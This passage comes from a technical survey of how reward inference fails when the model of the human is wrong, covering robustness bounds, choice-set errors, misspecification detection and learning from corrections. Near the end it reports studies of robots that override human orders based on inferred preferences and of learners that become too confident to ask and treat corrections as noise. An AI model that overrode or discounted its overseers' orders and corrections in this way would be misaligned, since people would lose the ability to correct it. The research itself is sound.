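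Skalse and Abate found this result surprising because designers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it is hard to find out afterwards which one a person used. But they pointed out that their standards allow no approximation, and that a nearly correct assumed discount factor would presumably lead to a nearly correct inferred reward.

They tested that presumption a year later. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the two standards with a distance between reward functions. To calculate it, they take all the rewards that differ from R only by potential shaping and redistribution, choose the one with the smallest Euclidean length, and rescale it to length 1. If s(R) is the result, the distance is

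d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ s(R₁) − s(R₂) ‖

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A flat reward, under which all policies are equally good, is 0.5 from every reward that isn't flat. The distance also limits how much someone can lose by acting on the wrong reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. In the example with options worth 10, 9 and 0, the Boltzmann learner's reward is 0.46 from the true one, almost as far as a flat reward, even though it identifies the best option.

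A model now counts as ε-robust if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one. Skalse and Abate proved that if the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the real one, none of the standard models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, provided that actions make some difference to what happens next. The same holds for any error in the transition function. The presumption of 2023 was therefore wrong in the worst case. Since a flat reward is never more than 0.5 from a reward that isn't flat, a learner with a slightly wrong discount factor has no better worst-case guarantee than one that ignores the behaviour and infers a flat reward.

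The figure of 0.5 comes from pairs like the two people going home. If two rewards are almost 1 apart and produce the same behaviour, any single reward the learner infers must be at least about 0.5 from one of them. By Skalse and Abate's formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between rewards, which is a large error. They describe rewards this far apart as nearly orthogonal, but orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart by the same formula.

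They illustrate errors in the transition function with a person walking on a slippery grid. When she tries to step right, she moves right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One possible reward gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. With matching rewards for the other directions, the two produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On firm ground, where she always moves straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

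### How extreme the counterexamples are

These results concern what a learner can guarantee, and one bad pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. In the loan example, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor overturned a preference worth 5 only because the repayment was 1,000. With that error, the repayment has to be more than 100 times the preference. In general, it has to exceed the preference divided by the error in the discount factor, so a smaller error requires a more extreme reward.

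A designer who can rule out such rewards may avoid the problem. Skalse and Abate give the case where only one transition carries any reward. The discount factor then does not affect which policies are optimal, so an error in it does no harm by the weaker standard. They also suggest that a learner might do well with high probability if the true reward is likely to be simple and the learner looks for simple rewards. As they point out in the later paper, the restriction must not exclude the true reward, which is hard to be sure of.

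Skalse and Abate also proved that if a demonstrator model is continuous, as the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can almost reverse how the inferred reward ranks policies. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee by 0.001 and β = 1. She takes tea 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference takes it 49.975% of the time. Their behaviour differs by only 0.05 percentage points, but their rewards rank the drinks in opposite order and so are a distance of 1 apart.

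Skalse and Abate agree that this example isn't very worrying, because few people have preferences that weak. But they show that setting a minimum size for the reward function doesn't rule out such examples. A reward function can be arbitrarily large and still contain only a tiny preference, because the rest can be reward shaping that doesn't affect behaviour.

Knowing a minimum strength for the person's preferences, measured after removing the shaping, would help. If the learner also knows the discount factor, the transition function and some upper limit on that strength, small enough changes in a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour always lead to small changes in the inferred ranking. This is because the model is continuous and never gives the same policy to two rewards that rank policies differently. The theorem is therefore mainly a warning about people whose preferences are very weak.

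### A bound on the average error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, and the learner picks the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable under its model. They measure the error in the inferred goal by the squared distance ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² between the inferred and true parameters, and the error in the demonstrator model by the KL divergence, which is how much worse the model predicts the person's actions than her own policy does.

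When actions are continuous, for any demonstrator model and any set of demonstrations, there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's but for whom the error in the inferred goal, measured as squared distance, is more than half the largest possible. This person's policy also has its highest probability density at the demonstrated actions.

In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and she prefers higher numbers when θ is higher. The learner sees one choice, close to 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, and the person is Boltzmann-rational except for one quirk. When θ is below 0.001, she overvalues a small interval around the number she chose, enough to multiply its probability density by a billion. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she still picks a number in it less than once in a thousand choices, so her policy as a whole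 is very close to the learner's model.

Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely. The quirk has to affect exactly the actions that the learner sees, and few choices in a large sample would show it.

They then assume that exactly one θ fits the data best and that policies are strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c > 0 everywhere. Under these assumptions,

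E ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[ KL(true policy ‖ model) ]

The average on the right covers only the true goal and the situations that the person actually visits, so errors elsewhere don't count.

With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof. Let L(θ) be the average log-probability that the learner's model gives to the person's choices if her goal is θ. The inferred goal θ̃ maximizes L, and the curvature of L puts L(θ\*) at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² below L(θ̃). No model can predict her choices better than her own policy, so L(θ̃) is at most the average log-probability under that policy. That average exceeds L(θ\*) by exactly the KL divergence, so L(θ̃) − L(θ\*) is no larger than the KL divergence, which gives the bound. This argument needs log-concavity only for the learner's model, which the designer can examine. Hong and colleagues assume it for the real person as well.

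The bound on the squared error in θ is proportional to the error in the demonstrator model. Reducing the model's error by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the bound on the error in θ by a factor of 10.

### What log-concavity requires

Log-concavity roughly means that as a parameter θ rises, an action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception in a 3-by-3 grid, where going up is the best first move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. A person who goes up might therefore have a low or a high θ, and a small change in her behaviour could move the learner's best estimate from one range to the other.

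The bound weakens as c gets smaller. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses between tea and coffee. Let θ be how much more she values tea than coffee, and let p be the probability that she takes tea. The curvature is then p(1 − p). If θ lies between −1 and 1, the curvature is at least 0.197, and the factor 2/c is about 10. If θ can be anywhere between −5 and 5, p can reach 99.3%, and the factor rises to about 300. The bound is weakest when people may be very reliable, because their choices then hardly change as their preferences get stronger. If the learner sets no limit on θ, no positive c exists.

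Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence for two common biases. If the person's discount factor is γ\* and the learner assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2 |A| R_max × |γ̃ − γ\*| / ( (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*) )

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. A similar bound covers false beliefs about how the world responds to actions. Both bounds reach zero as the bias disappears, but they can be very loose. In Hong and colleagues' own grids there are five actions, the largest reward is 3 and the discount factor is 0.98. If the person's discount factor were 0.97, the formula would give 500, although a model that guessed uniformly among five actions would have a divergence of at most log 5, or 1.6. The formula shows that a small enough bias does little harm, but not that a bias of 0.01 is small enough.

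### Tests in grids and a landing game

The experiments are better evidence of how much biases of realistic size distort the inferred goal. Hong and colleagues used three 8-by-4 grids with a goal, some lava and a waypoint. Stopping at the waypoint earned a reward of 1, and reaching the goal, which was farther away, earned θ = 3. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The simulated people either underestimated this chance, which made them too willing to take the dangerous route to the goal, or discounted future rewards too steeply, which made them stop at the waypoint. The learner assumed neither bias and had to infer θ from a range of 1 to 4.

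In all three grids, the error in θ rose gradually as the KL divergence grew, and small divergences never produced large errors. The divergence predicted the error better than the size of the bias did. The same false belief about slipping distorted the inferred goal most in the grid where it changed people's behaviour most.

The results were similar in a version of Lunar Lander with continuous actions, where θ was the horizontal position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the lander, and others had not finished learning to fly. Hong and colleagues gave the learner 10,000 observations at a time and averaged over 10 samples.

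They also collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the pooled flights and used it in place of the human pilot. The learner's model was a mixture of this program and a near-optimal pilot, and the error in θ fell as the program's share increased.

This is weaker evidence about people than it may seem. At one end of the scale, the learner's model was the program that produced the behaviour, so the test shows what happens when a model moves directly towards the correct one. A researcher improving a model of human pilots doesn't have the correct model to aim for, and might fix one error while making another worse. The learner in all these experiments also had to infer only a single number, such as the position of a landing pad. That leaves no room for hidden rewards that are given early and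 taken back later, which make Skalse and Abate's results so severe.

### Why both conclusions can be true

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people lead to better inferences about what they want, while Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can ruin the inference. These conclusions are compatible, partly because the two groups measure error in the inferred goal differently.

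| | True preference for tea | Inferred preference | Squared distance | Skalse and Abate's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference, reversed | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.000004 | 1 |
| β is 1.1, learner assumes 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The first row is close to a perfect result by squared distance but the worst possible result by Skalse and Abate's distance, because the learner ranks the drinks in the wrong order. In the second row, the learner gets the strength of the preference wrong but ranks the drinks correctly. Skalse and Abate criticise the squared distance because it can be tiny for rewards that rank policies in opposite orders and huge for rewards that rank them identically. However, their own distance does not measure how much the person cares, so serving the wrong drink to someone who is almost indifferent counts as a total failure.

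Hong and colleagues considered measuring how well a robot would perform with the inferred reward, but decided against it because some environments magnify small errors and the designer may not know where the robot will work. The same problems are a reason not to rely too much on their own bound. In the opening example, the difference between a later reward of 0.89 and one of 2 did not affect the original choice but reversed the next one.

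The assumptions differ as well. Hong and colleagues assume that only one θ fits the data best, which excludes the pairs of rewards that Skalse and Abate's theorems rely on. They treat ambiguity about which reward fits best as a separate problem, but the loan example shows that it makes a wrong discount factor more harmful. Skalse and Abate also consider every possible reward, whereas Hong and colleagues consider only the true one and the situations that arise under it.

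A designer's choice between the two depends mostly on how much she already knows about the goal. If only a few quantities are unknown and she has good reason to trust the rest of the reward function, a modest error in the demonstrator model will probably do modest harm. If the reward could be almost anything, she can't count on that, even if her model predicts behaviour almost perfectly. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically bad result without knowing it.

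### Options the person did not have

A learner can also be wrong about what the person could have done instead. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both packets concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

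The Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over everything the person could have chosen, so a robot that includes an option she didn't have can draw the wrong conclusion from her choice. Suppose a shop sells a flashy packet and a plain one, β = 3, and each packet is worth 1 to a shopper who prefers it and 0 to one who doesn't. If the shopper saw only the flashy packet, buying it is no evidence that she prefers it. A robot that assumes she saw both packets will update by about 20 to 1 in favour of her preferring flashy packaging, and by another 20 to 1 each time she buys it again.

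Freedman and colleagues simulated a person demonstrating a route past patches of lava in four 20-by-20 grids. For each type of error in the robot's assumptions about the person's options, they drew the real and assumed options at random 24 times. Regret here is the reward the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the real options.

| Could the person take the best route? | Options the robot assumed | Average regret |
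|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones and more | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some real, some not | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones and more | 0.228 |
| No | Some real, some not | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so the error usually made no difference to what the robot did. The large average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret. The worst, at 24.7, accounts for half of that average.

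Disastrous inferences happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot considers. Suppose a person has only two routes, both long and crossing a lot of lava, and she takes the slightly better one. If the robot wrongly assumes she could have taken one of several short, safe routes, it infers that she likes lava and long walks. This can't happen if the best route was available to her, because she would have taken it. It also can't happen if she had more than one real option and the robot considers all of them, because at least one is worse than the one she chose.

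The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would choose the same route from either set of options, swapping the real set and the assumed set reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is therefore exactly zero when each arrangement is equally likely. Real mistakes about people's options are unlikely to be so evenly balanced. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as someone might on hearing the word "goal", but the robot assumed she had also considered stopping elsewhere. This error led to a regret of 0.67.

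Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options, since this makes the disasters in the last row less likely. There is also a good argument for erring towards too few. If the robot considers only options that the person really had, a person who chooses the best of her options also chooses the best of the robot's, so her true goal never predicts her choice worse than chance, just as with the optimal people in Ghosal and colleagues' argument. The peanut robot went wrong by assuming too many options. In the table, assuming too few led to an average loss of 0.04, while assuming too many led to a loss of 0.228 when the person couldn't take the best route. A designer who knows that people often overlook the best option may therefore do better with a short list of options that people certainly considered.

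### Mixing demonstrations with other feedback

If a model of demonstrations is wrong, other kinds of feedback might make up for it. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method that infers one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, where a person halts a robot that is doing badly. The method extends AVRIL, the earlier fast method that Bajgar and colleagues used as a baseline. It has a separate model of how people produce each kind of feedback, and it multiplies the probabilities from these models.

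They then made the simulated people differ from these models. Comparisons and demonstrations were noisier than the learner assumed, ratings had extra random error, and people stopped the robot either more or less readily than expected. The scores below are for two small grids, where 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward and 0 matches random behaviour. Each cell shows the ten-run average before and after the change.

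| Feedback that departs from its model | Cliff grid, this type alone | Cliff grid, all four types | Sparse grid, this type alone | Sparse grid, all four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 100 → 90 | 80 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 100 → 38 | 95 → 10 | 100 → 50 |
| Ratings | 41 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 59 → 30 | 100 → 100 |
| Stops | 84 → 29 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
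| All four | | 100 → 43 | | 100 → 50 |

Combining the feedback types almost removed the damage from bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not from bad demonstrations. Getting only the demonstrations wrong did about as much harm as getting everything wrong.

This may be because the assumed β determines how much each source counts when data is limited. Suppose the other feedback favours the true goal by 50 to 1, and a careless demonstration favours a wrong goal. If β matches how careless the person was, the demonstration might favour the wrong goal by only 3 to 1, and the true goal still wins. If β is set for a careful person, the demonstration might favour the wrong goal by 1,000 to 1, and the wrong goal wins by 20 to 1. In these grids the learner had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops but only one demonstration, so there were no others to average out its mistakes.

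The test doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from the wrong model. Noisier feedback contains less information, so even a learner that knew the right noise level would have lost some accuracy. Baur and colleagues don't report a comparison with such a learner for these tests. They used only simulated feedback, and acknowledge that real people may be biased or inconsistent in ways that their simulations leave out. If the same misunderstanding affected a person's demonstrations, comparisons and ratings, combining them would not correct it.

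### People who are still learning

Someone who is still finding out how good her options are may try one because she knows little about it, and a learner that uses a standard model will wrongly infer that she prefers that option.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, consider an observer who watches a friend play slot machines. The observer sees which machines the friend plays but not what they pay. The aim is to infer what the friend currently believes about the machines, since these beliefs drive her choices and may differ from the true payouts. In their main model, the friend plays machine a with probability

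q(a) = v( (μ(a) − κ) / σ(a) )

where μ(a) is her estimate of its average payout, σ(a) is her uncertainty about that estimate, v is an increasing function such as the normal distribution function, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose she plays the first of two machines 80% of the time. If v is the normal distribution function and her uncertainty about each machine is 1, she thinks the first pays 1.68 more on average. If her uncertainty about each is 0.5, she thinks it pays only 0.84 more. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers a difference of log 4, or 1.39, in both cases. The standard model's error therefore changes as she gains experience, even if her behaviour looks the same.

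The observer can correct for this because the player's uncertainty depends on how often she has played each machine, not on what it paid. If the observer also knows the player's initial uncertainty, how variable the payouts are and the exact probabilities q, he can rearrange the formula to recover all the differences between her estimates. In practice he has to estimate q, and small errors matter more as the player settles on a favourite. Mistaking a probability of 50% for 50.9% changes v⁻¹(q) by 0.02, but mistaking 99% for 99.9% changes it by 0.76.

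Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the friend was still likely to play both the machine she chose and her eventual favourite. The better she is at finding the best machine, the fewer such rounds there are. They also let her depart somewhat from the assumed rule, and bound the error by combining the size of this departure with the error in the estimated probabilities. Even so, the observer learns only what she believed about the machines. If she gave up on a good machine after an unlucky start, even a perfect reconstruction of her beliefs will underrate it.

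## What happens when none of the candidate models is right

Joint inference still worked well when Losey and O'Malley mixed random actions into the demonstrations. A consistent habit that none of the candidate models describes is a harder test.

Suppose the teacher in the four-screw example always shows screw 1, perhaps because she thinks the shortest screw is the clearest example. Her goal is B, under which all four screws count as short, rather than A, under which only screws 1 and 2 do. The learner still expects her to be either random or purposeful, which would mean usually showing the longest short screw.

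| Learner | Belief in A after one showing | Belief in A after ten showings |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a purposeful teacher | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Assumes a random teacher | 0.667 | 0.999 |
| Prior averaging | 0.653 | 0.998 |
| Joint inference | 0.653 | 0.999 |

Averaging over the candidate models does not help here. A random teacher shows screw 1 half the time under goal A and a quarter of the time under goal B, so each showing doubles the odds in favour of A. A purposeful teacher would hardly ever show it under either goal, so the joint learner soon concludes that the teacher is random. The learner that assumes a purposeful teacher describes her least accurately, but it does the least harm because it treats every showing as an uninformative slip.

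Adding the right candidate would solve the problem, but the designer has to think of it in advance. Suppose the learner assigns a 1% prior probability to teachers who show the shortest screw 90% of the time and each of the others 1/30 of the time. After ten showings, its belief in A is 53% instead of 99.9%. That is close to the right answer, because such a teacher favors the shortest screw under either goal, so her choice is no evidence of which goal she has.

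### Where the belief settles

The learner's belief moves towards whichever pair of goal and strategy predicts the behaviour best. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence that Hong and colleagues used. For a policy p and a model q, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(u) log( p(u) / q(u) )

The sum is over actions. The divergence is zero if the model is exactly right, and it grows as the model gives lower probabilities to actions the person often takes.

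Each action u multiplies the odds of one pair over another by q₁(u)/q₂(u). The logarithm of the odds therefore changes, on average, by

KL(p ‖ q₂) − KL(p ‖ q₁)

per observation. With enough independent observations, these changes outweigh any prior that gives both pairs some probability, and the belief concentrates on the pair with the smallest divergence. If the learner sees the person in several situations, what counts is the average divergence over those situations.

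The shortest-screw teacher puts all her probability on screw 1, so each divergence is −log q(1). With a random teacher, it is 0.69 for goal A and 1.39 for goal B. With a purposeful teacher, it is 3.40 for either goal. The first two differ by log 2, which is why the odds of A over B double with each showing. Even a learner that initially favoured B by 1,000 to 1 would prefer A after ten showings.

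Inference favors the pair of goal and model that best predicts the teacher's actions, whether or not the goal is right. Hong and colleagues' bound limits the error in the inferred goal when the model predicts actions well given the true goal. But in this example, the two pairs with goal B give the teacher's only action a probability of at most 25%.

### Good predictions and wrong goals

Steinhardt and Evans make the same point about machine learning in general. Training rewards a system for predicting observed data, and nobody observes a person's values. A small gain in predictive accuracy can therefore come with a large error about what the person wants.

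Some of their cases involve biases that the model leaves out, like Alice's procrastination. Forgetfulness is another such bias. If someone keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them, a learner that doesn't model memory may infer that she likes resetting passwords. Standard models of limited information don't easily capture this, because people forget some strings of characters and not others.

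Other cases involve what the person knows or believes. Suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew this has to find another reason for the trip, such as wanting a walk. Someone else might take a drug that is widely known not to work. She may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. Each explanation implies a different preference, but the learner sees only that she took the pill.

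Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that models her plan could predict all 100, but only if it gets the details right. Suppose the first learner gives her actual action a probability of 99% on each boring day and 1% on the last day, while the second gives it 94% every day. The data then favour the first learner by 1.8 to 1 after one project and by about 350 to 1 after ten.

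Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect the right explanation to predict finer details better, such as which chapters she studies before an exam. But they give a discouraging precedent. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet the language models that best predicted the next word represented text more like a chain. The tree structure mattered only in uncommon cases, so modelling it hardly improved the average score.

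Short records make plans even harder to see. Online services mostly have brief snapshots of many people, and a snapshot from day 40 of the boring work doesn't show the goal. Combining snapshots from different people doesn't fully solve this. Steinhardt and Evans compare it to a series of polls in which a candidate gains two points. The gain could mean that 2% of voters switched to her, or that 6% did and 4% left. Similarly, two people who act differently may have different plans or be at different stages of the same one. Some services follow one person for years but record only what she does online, so they may record her reading course notes every evening and miss the exam and the job that followed.

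New circumstances can expose some of these errors. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the person will probably take it, and a learner that inferred she enjoyed the work will have predicted wrongly. But Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. Perhaps he is in denial about the health effects, or thinks he will relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well with or without the treatment. People who doubt the theory rely on what they know about addiction.

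### Low reliability as a warning

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to detect that no candidate goal fits. The robot infers the goal θ together with the rationality parameter β. A person's actions should look fairly reliable under her actual goal if it is on the robot's list, and careless under every listed goal if it isn't. The robot therefore flags a problem when the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every θ.

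A low β also keeps the robot from inferring too much from a demonstration. At β = 0, the Boltzmann model gives every movement the same probability whatever the goal, so a demonstration does not change the robot's belief about θ. The robot keeps θ at a fixed length so that it can compare values of β across goals.

Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. The robot's candidate goals combined three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 combinations of these features, along with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

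| What people tried to do | Did the robot have this feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β for 10 of the 12 demonstrations, and the right goal from all 12 together |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No clear goal, with low β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop" with high β from some demonstrations, no clear goal from others |
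| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | An unclear goal from one demonstration, the right goal from all 12 together |

The first two rows show what Bobu and colleagues hoped for. In the third row, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot found an explanation that fit well but was wrong. In the last row, the robot added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path. The best movement by that measure lowers the cup to the table immediately and then slides it along, but most people lowered it gradually. They looked careless because the designer's formula didn't match what they meant by "close to the table".

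The full calculation is too slow when a person pushes the arm while it is moving. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β from how much effort the push wasted:

β̂ = k / ( 2λ ( ‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖² ) )

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the assumed penalty on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down and wastes little effort. But a person trying to turn the cup upright may also lower it by accident, and if height is the only feature in the robot's model, most of that person's effort looks wasted, so the robot infers a low β.

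In recordings from 12 other people, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017). A third group of 12 then corrected the robot as it learned. Estimating β led to lower regret than a fixed β when the model lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), and there was no detectable difference when the model included it (p = 0.9991).

Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes in the robot's behaviour (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate it as better at understanding or completing the task. The result is useful but limited, because a robot whose model leaves out cup angle can avoid learning something false from the correction but still carries the cup at the wrong angle.

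### Why carelessness and a missing feature look alike

A low β may mean that the person is careless or that she is carefully pursuing something the robot can't represent. One demonstration is often not enough to tell which, because a detour around an obstacle invisible to the robot looks like poor steering. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong Boltzmann model. A person who knows exactly what the robot knows but discounts the future hyperbolically could produce the same low β.

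The robot should respond differently in the two cases. If she is careless, more demonstrations will average out her mistakes, and the robot loses little by ignoring one. If a feature is missing, ignoring her means ignoring what she cares about. Repeated deviations are one clue that a feature is missing. If twelve paths all bend away from the same chair, the bends are unlikely to all be accidents. The value of β alone doesn't show this pattern, so someone would have to look for it separately.

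Bobu and colleagues expect that as the list of possible goals grows, it will become harder for a robot to detect that none of them is right, because almost any single action will fit some goal on the list. The robot needs to see many varied actions before it finds that no one goal explains them all.

Noise is also a harmless explanation only if it predicts the same behaviour under every goal. In the screw example it doesn't, because a random teacher still keeps to the short screws, and there are fewer of them under goal A. The learner becomes certain of the wrong goal because it attributes the teacher's habit of choosing the shortest screw to randomness.

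### A learning rule that tolerates mistakes

Ignoring a badly explained correction wastes it if the person was only clumsy. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, try to extract the right goal from clumsy corrections instead. Their robot keeps one estimate of θ and updates it after each push:

new θ = old θ + α (g + ĝ)

The term g is an ordinary learning rule that favours the result of the push over what the robot would have done by itself, and α is the step size. The term ĝ is a correction that a neural network learns in advance from simulated people.

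The network is trained to make each update bring the estimate closer to the true θ. If θ is a single number, the update must go in the right direction and be less than twice the current error. For example, if the estimate is 0 and the true value is 1, an update of 1.5 leaves an error of 0.5, but one of 2.5 leaves an error of 1.5. Under the original rule, a person who pushes too hard can make the estimate swing back and forth past the right answer. The network learns to adjust the updates so that a wider range of pushes leads to the same goal.

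The method depends on a roughly correct prior over people's goals, θ, so Mehta and colleagues trained it on such a prior and a model of noisy people. They tested it on 250 simulated drivers on a highway and 100 simulated people correcting a robot arm. It outperformed the alternatives, including Bobu and colleagues' method, when the simulated people behaved much as they had in training. Its advantage disappeared when the drivers were much noisier and more biased. When people's goals came from a different prior, it did no better than the existing methods in either setting.

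Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a cup. With the new rule, they spent less time on corrections and the robot had lower regret (p < 0.05 for both). Two of the three tasks matched goals from the training prior, but the third, keeping the cup upright and away from all objects, did not. The significance tests pool all three tasks, so they don't show whether the new rule helped on the third.

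Mehta and colleagues' evidence supports using the new rule when people are clumsy but their goals are familiar. The rule may be unsuitable when the goal is unfamiliar, because it pulls the estimate towards goals that the designer expected. Mehta and colleagues therefore limit the correction to the size of the original update, and warn that a stronger one could stop people from teaching anything outside the expected regions.

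### Slowing the growth of confidence

A more general precaution is to count each observation as less than a full piece of evidence. With a tempered likelihood, the learner raises every probability to a power η between 0 and 1:

b(θ, φ) ∝ b₀(θ, φ) × Π π(u | x, θ, φ)^η

At η = 1 this is ordinary joint inference, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the behaviour. At η = 0.2, five observations count as one. In the shortest-screw case, the learner's belief in A after ten showings is then 80% instead of 99.9%.

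After 50 demonstrations, the learner is still 99.9% confident in the wrong conclusion. Tempering doesn't change which pair predicts best, so it only delays the mistake, and it delays correct conclusions by the same factor. The designer could instead lower η as the data grow, so that all the observations together never count as more than two. The learner would then stay near 80% confident in this example, but it would also stay uncertain about people whose behavior it models perfectly.

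The delay is still useful if someone uses it to resolve the uncertainty. A learner that is 80% sure has a reason to ask a question, and one answer about screw 3 could clear up the confusion that another 40 demonstrations of screw 1 would only add to.

### Checks on new behaviour

A designer has to check separately whether any of the candidate models is good, because updating doesn't show this. The simplest way is to hold back some behaviour and see whether the learner predicts it. Goal A with a random teacher predicts screw 1 half the time, so it gives ten showings in a row a probability of only 1 in 1,024. A designer who flags a model when the probability of the run falls below 1 in 100 would flag this one after seven showings.

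But suppose the teacher with goal B shows screws 1 and 2 equally often because she can't see screws 3 and 4 at the back of the drawer. A model with goal A and a random teacher now predicts her behaviour perfectly. After ten showings, five of each screw, the learner is again 99.9% sure of A. Further showings from the same drawer will always pass a check against this model, as would Bob's smoking.

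Held-back behaviour is therefore more informative if it comes from different circumstances, for example after someone has emptied the drawer onto the table. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what the person does on day 100. They also mention giving more weight to decisions made after long thought or a trial period, on the view that these better reflect what people value. This is another assumption about how wants produce actions, though perhaps easier to accept than the assumption that people are always nearly rational.

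### When the robot sees no reason to ask

A robot that becomes too sure of a wrong answer stops asking questions. Suppose the screw-sorting robot loses 1 for each screw it puts in the wrong pile and 0.05 for each question it asks. It should ask about screw 3 whenever it estimates its chance of a mistake to be above 5%. With joint inference and the shortest-screw teacher, it asks after each of the first four showings. After the fifth, it is 97% sure of A, so it stops asking and puts screw 3 in the wrong pile every time.

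The teacher can still correct the robot. Suppose the robot expects people to object to 95% of its mistakes and 5% of its correct choices. Each objection then favours B by 19 to 1, so it takes three objections after ten showings for the robot to favour B, and five after 20 showings. If goal B had never been on the robot's list, no number of objections would be enough. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes this danger for systems that modify themselves. It argues that a system that discards a concept like consent because it seems irrelevant to its reward will treat corrections about consent as noise. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

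In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a person orders one of several actions at each step, and the robot either obeys or takes the action it infers she would prefer. The person knows her reward function but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot learns about the reward from her orders.

If the robot's model is right, it can do better than always obeying by ignoring a person's mistaken orders. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot acting on its average belief about θ never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys. If its prior gave the true θ some probability, it eventually obeys only the orders that are best.

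They then simulated robots with wrong models in a task with ten actions and ten features. A robot that used no prior and acted on the θ that best explained the person's orders took the same actions whatever β it assumed, because a wrong β only rescales θ. Missing features were more serious, because a robot that lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed too rarely and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient, but it still eventually did as well as possible.

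A tea-making robot illustrates why a missing feature leads to disobedience. Suppose the robot can add no sugar, one spoonful or two, and scores each cup by multiplying the number of spoonfuls by an unknown weight. If the weight is positive, two spoonfuls are best, and if it is negative, none is best. No weight makes one spoonful better than both alternatives, so the robot can't conclude that a person likes one spoonful best, however often she orders it.

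Milli and colleagues turned this into a check. The robot obeys the first ten orders and tests, for each order separately, whether the θ that best explains the order also makes it the best action. If the model has enough features, this should nearly always be true. If it is often false, the robot treats its model as incomplete and keeps obeying. In their simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

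They advise designers to risk including too many features rather than too few. This is in some tension with Bobu and colleagues' warning that richer models make errors harder to detect. However, a robot with extra features takes longer to become confident enough to disobey, so a designer may reasonably accept slower detection.

### Errors that a shutdown order cannot correct

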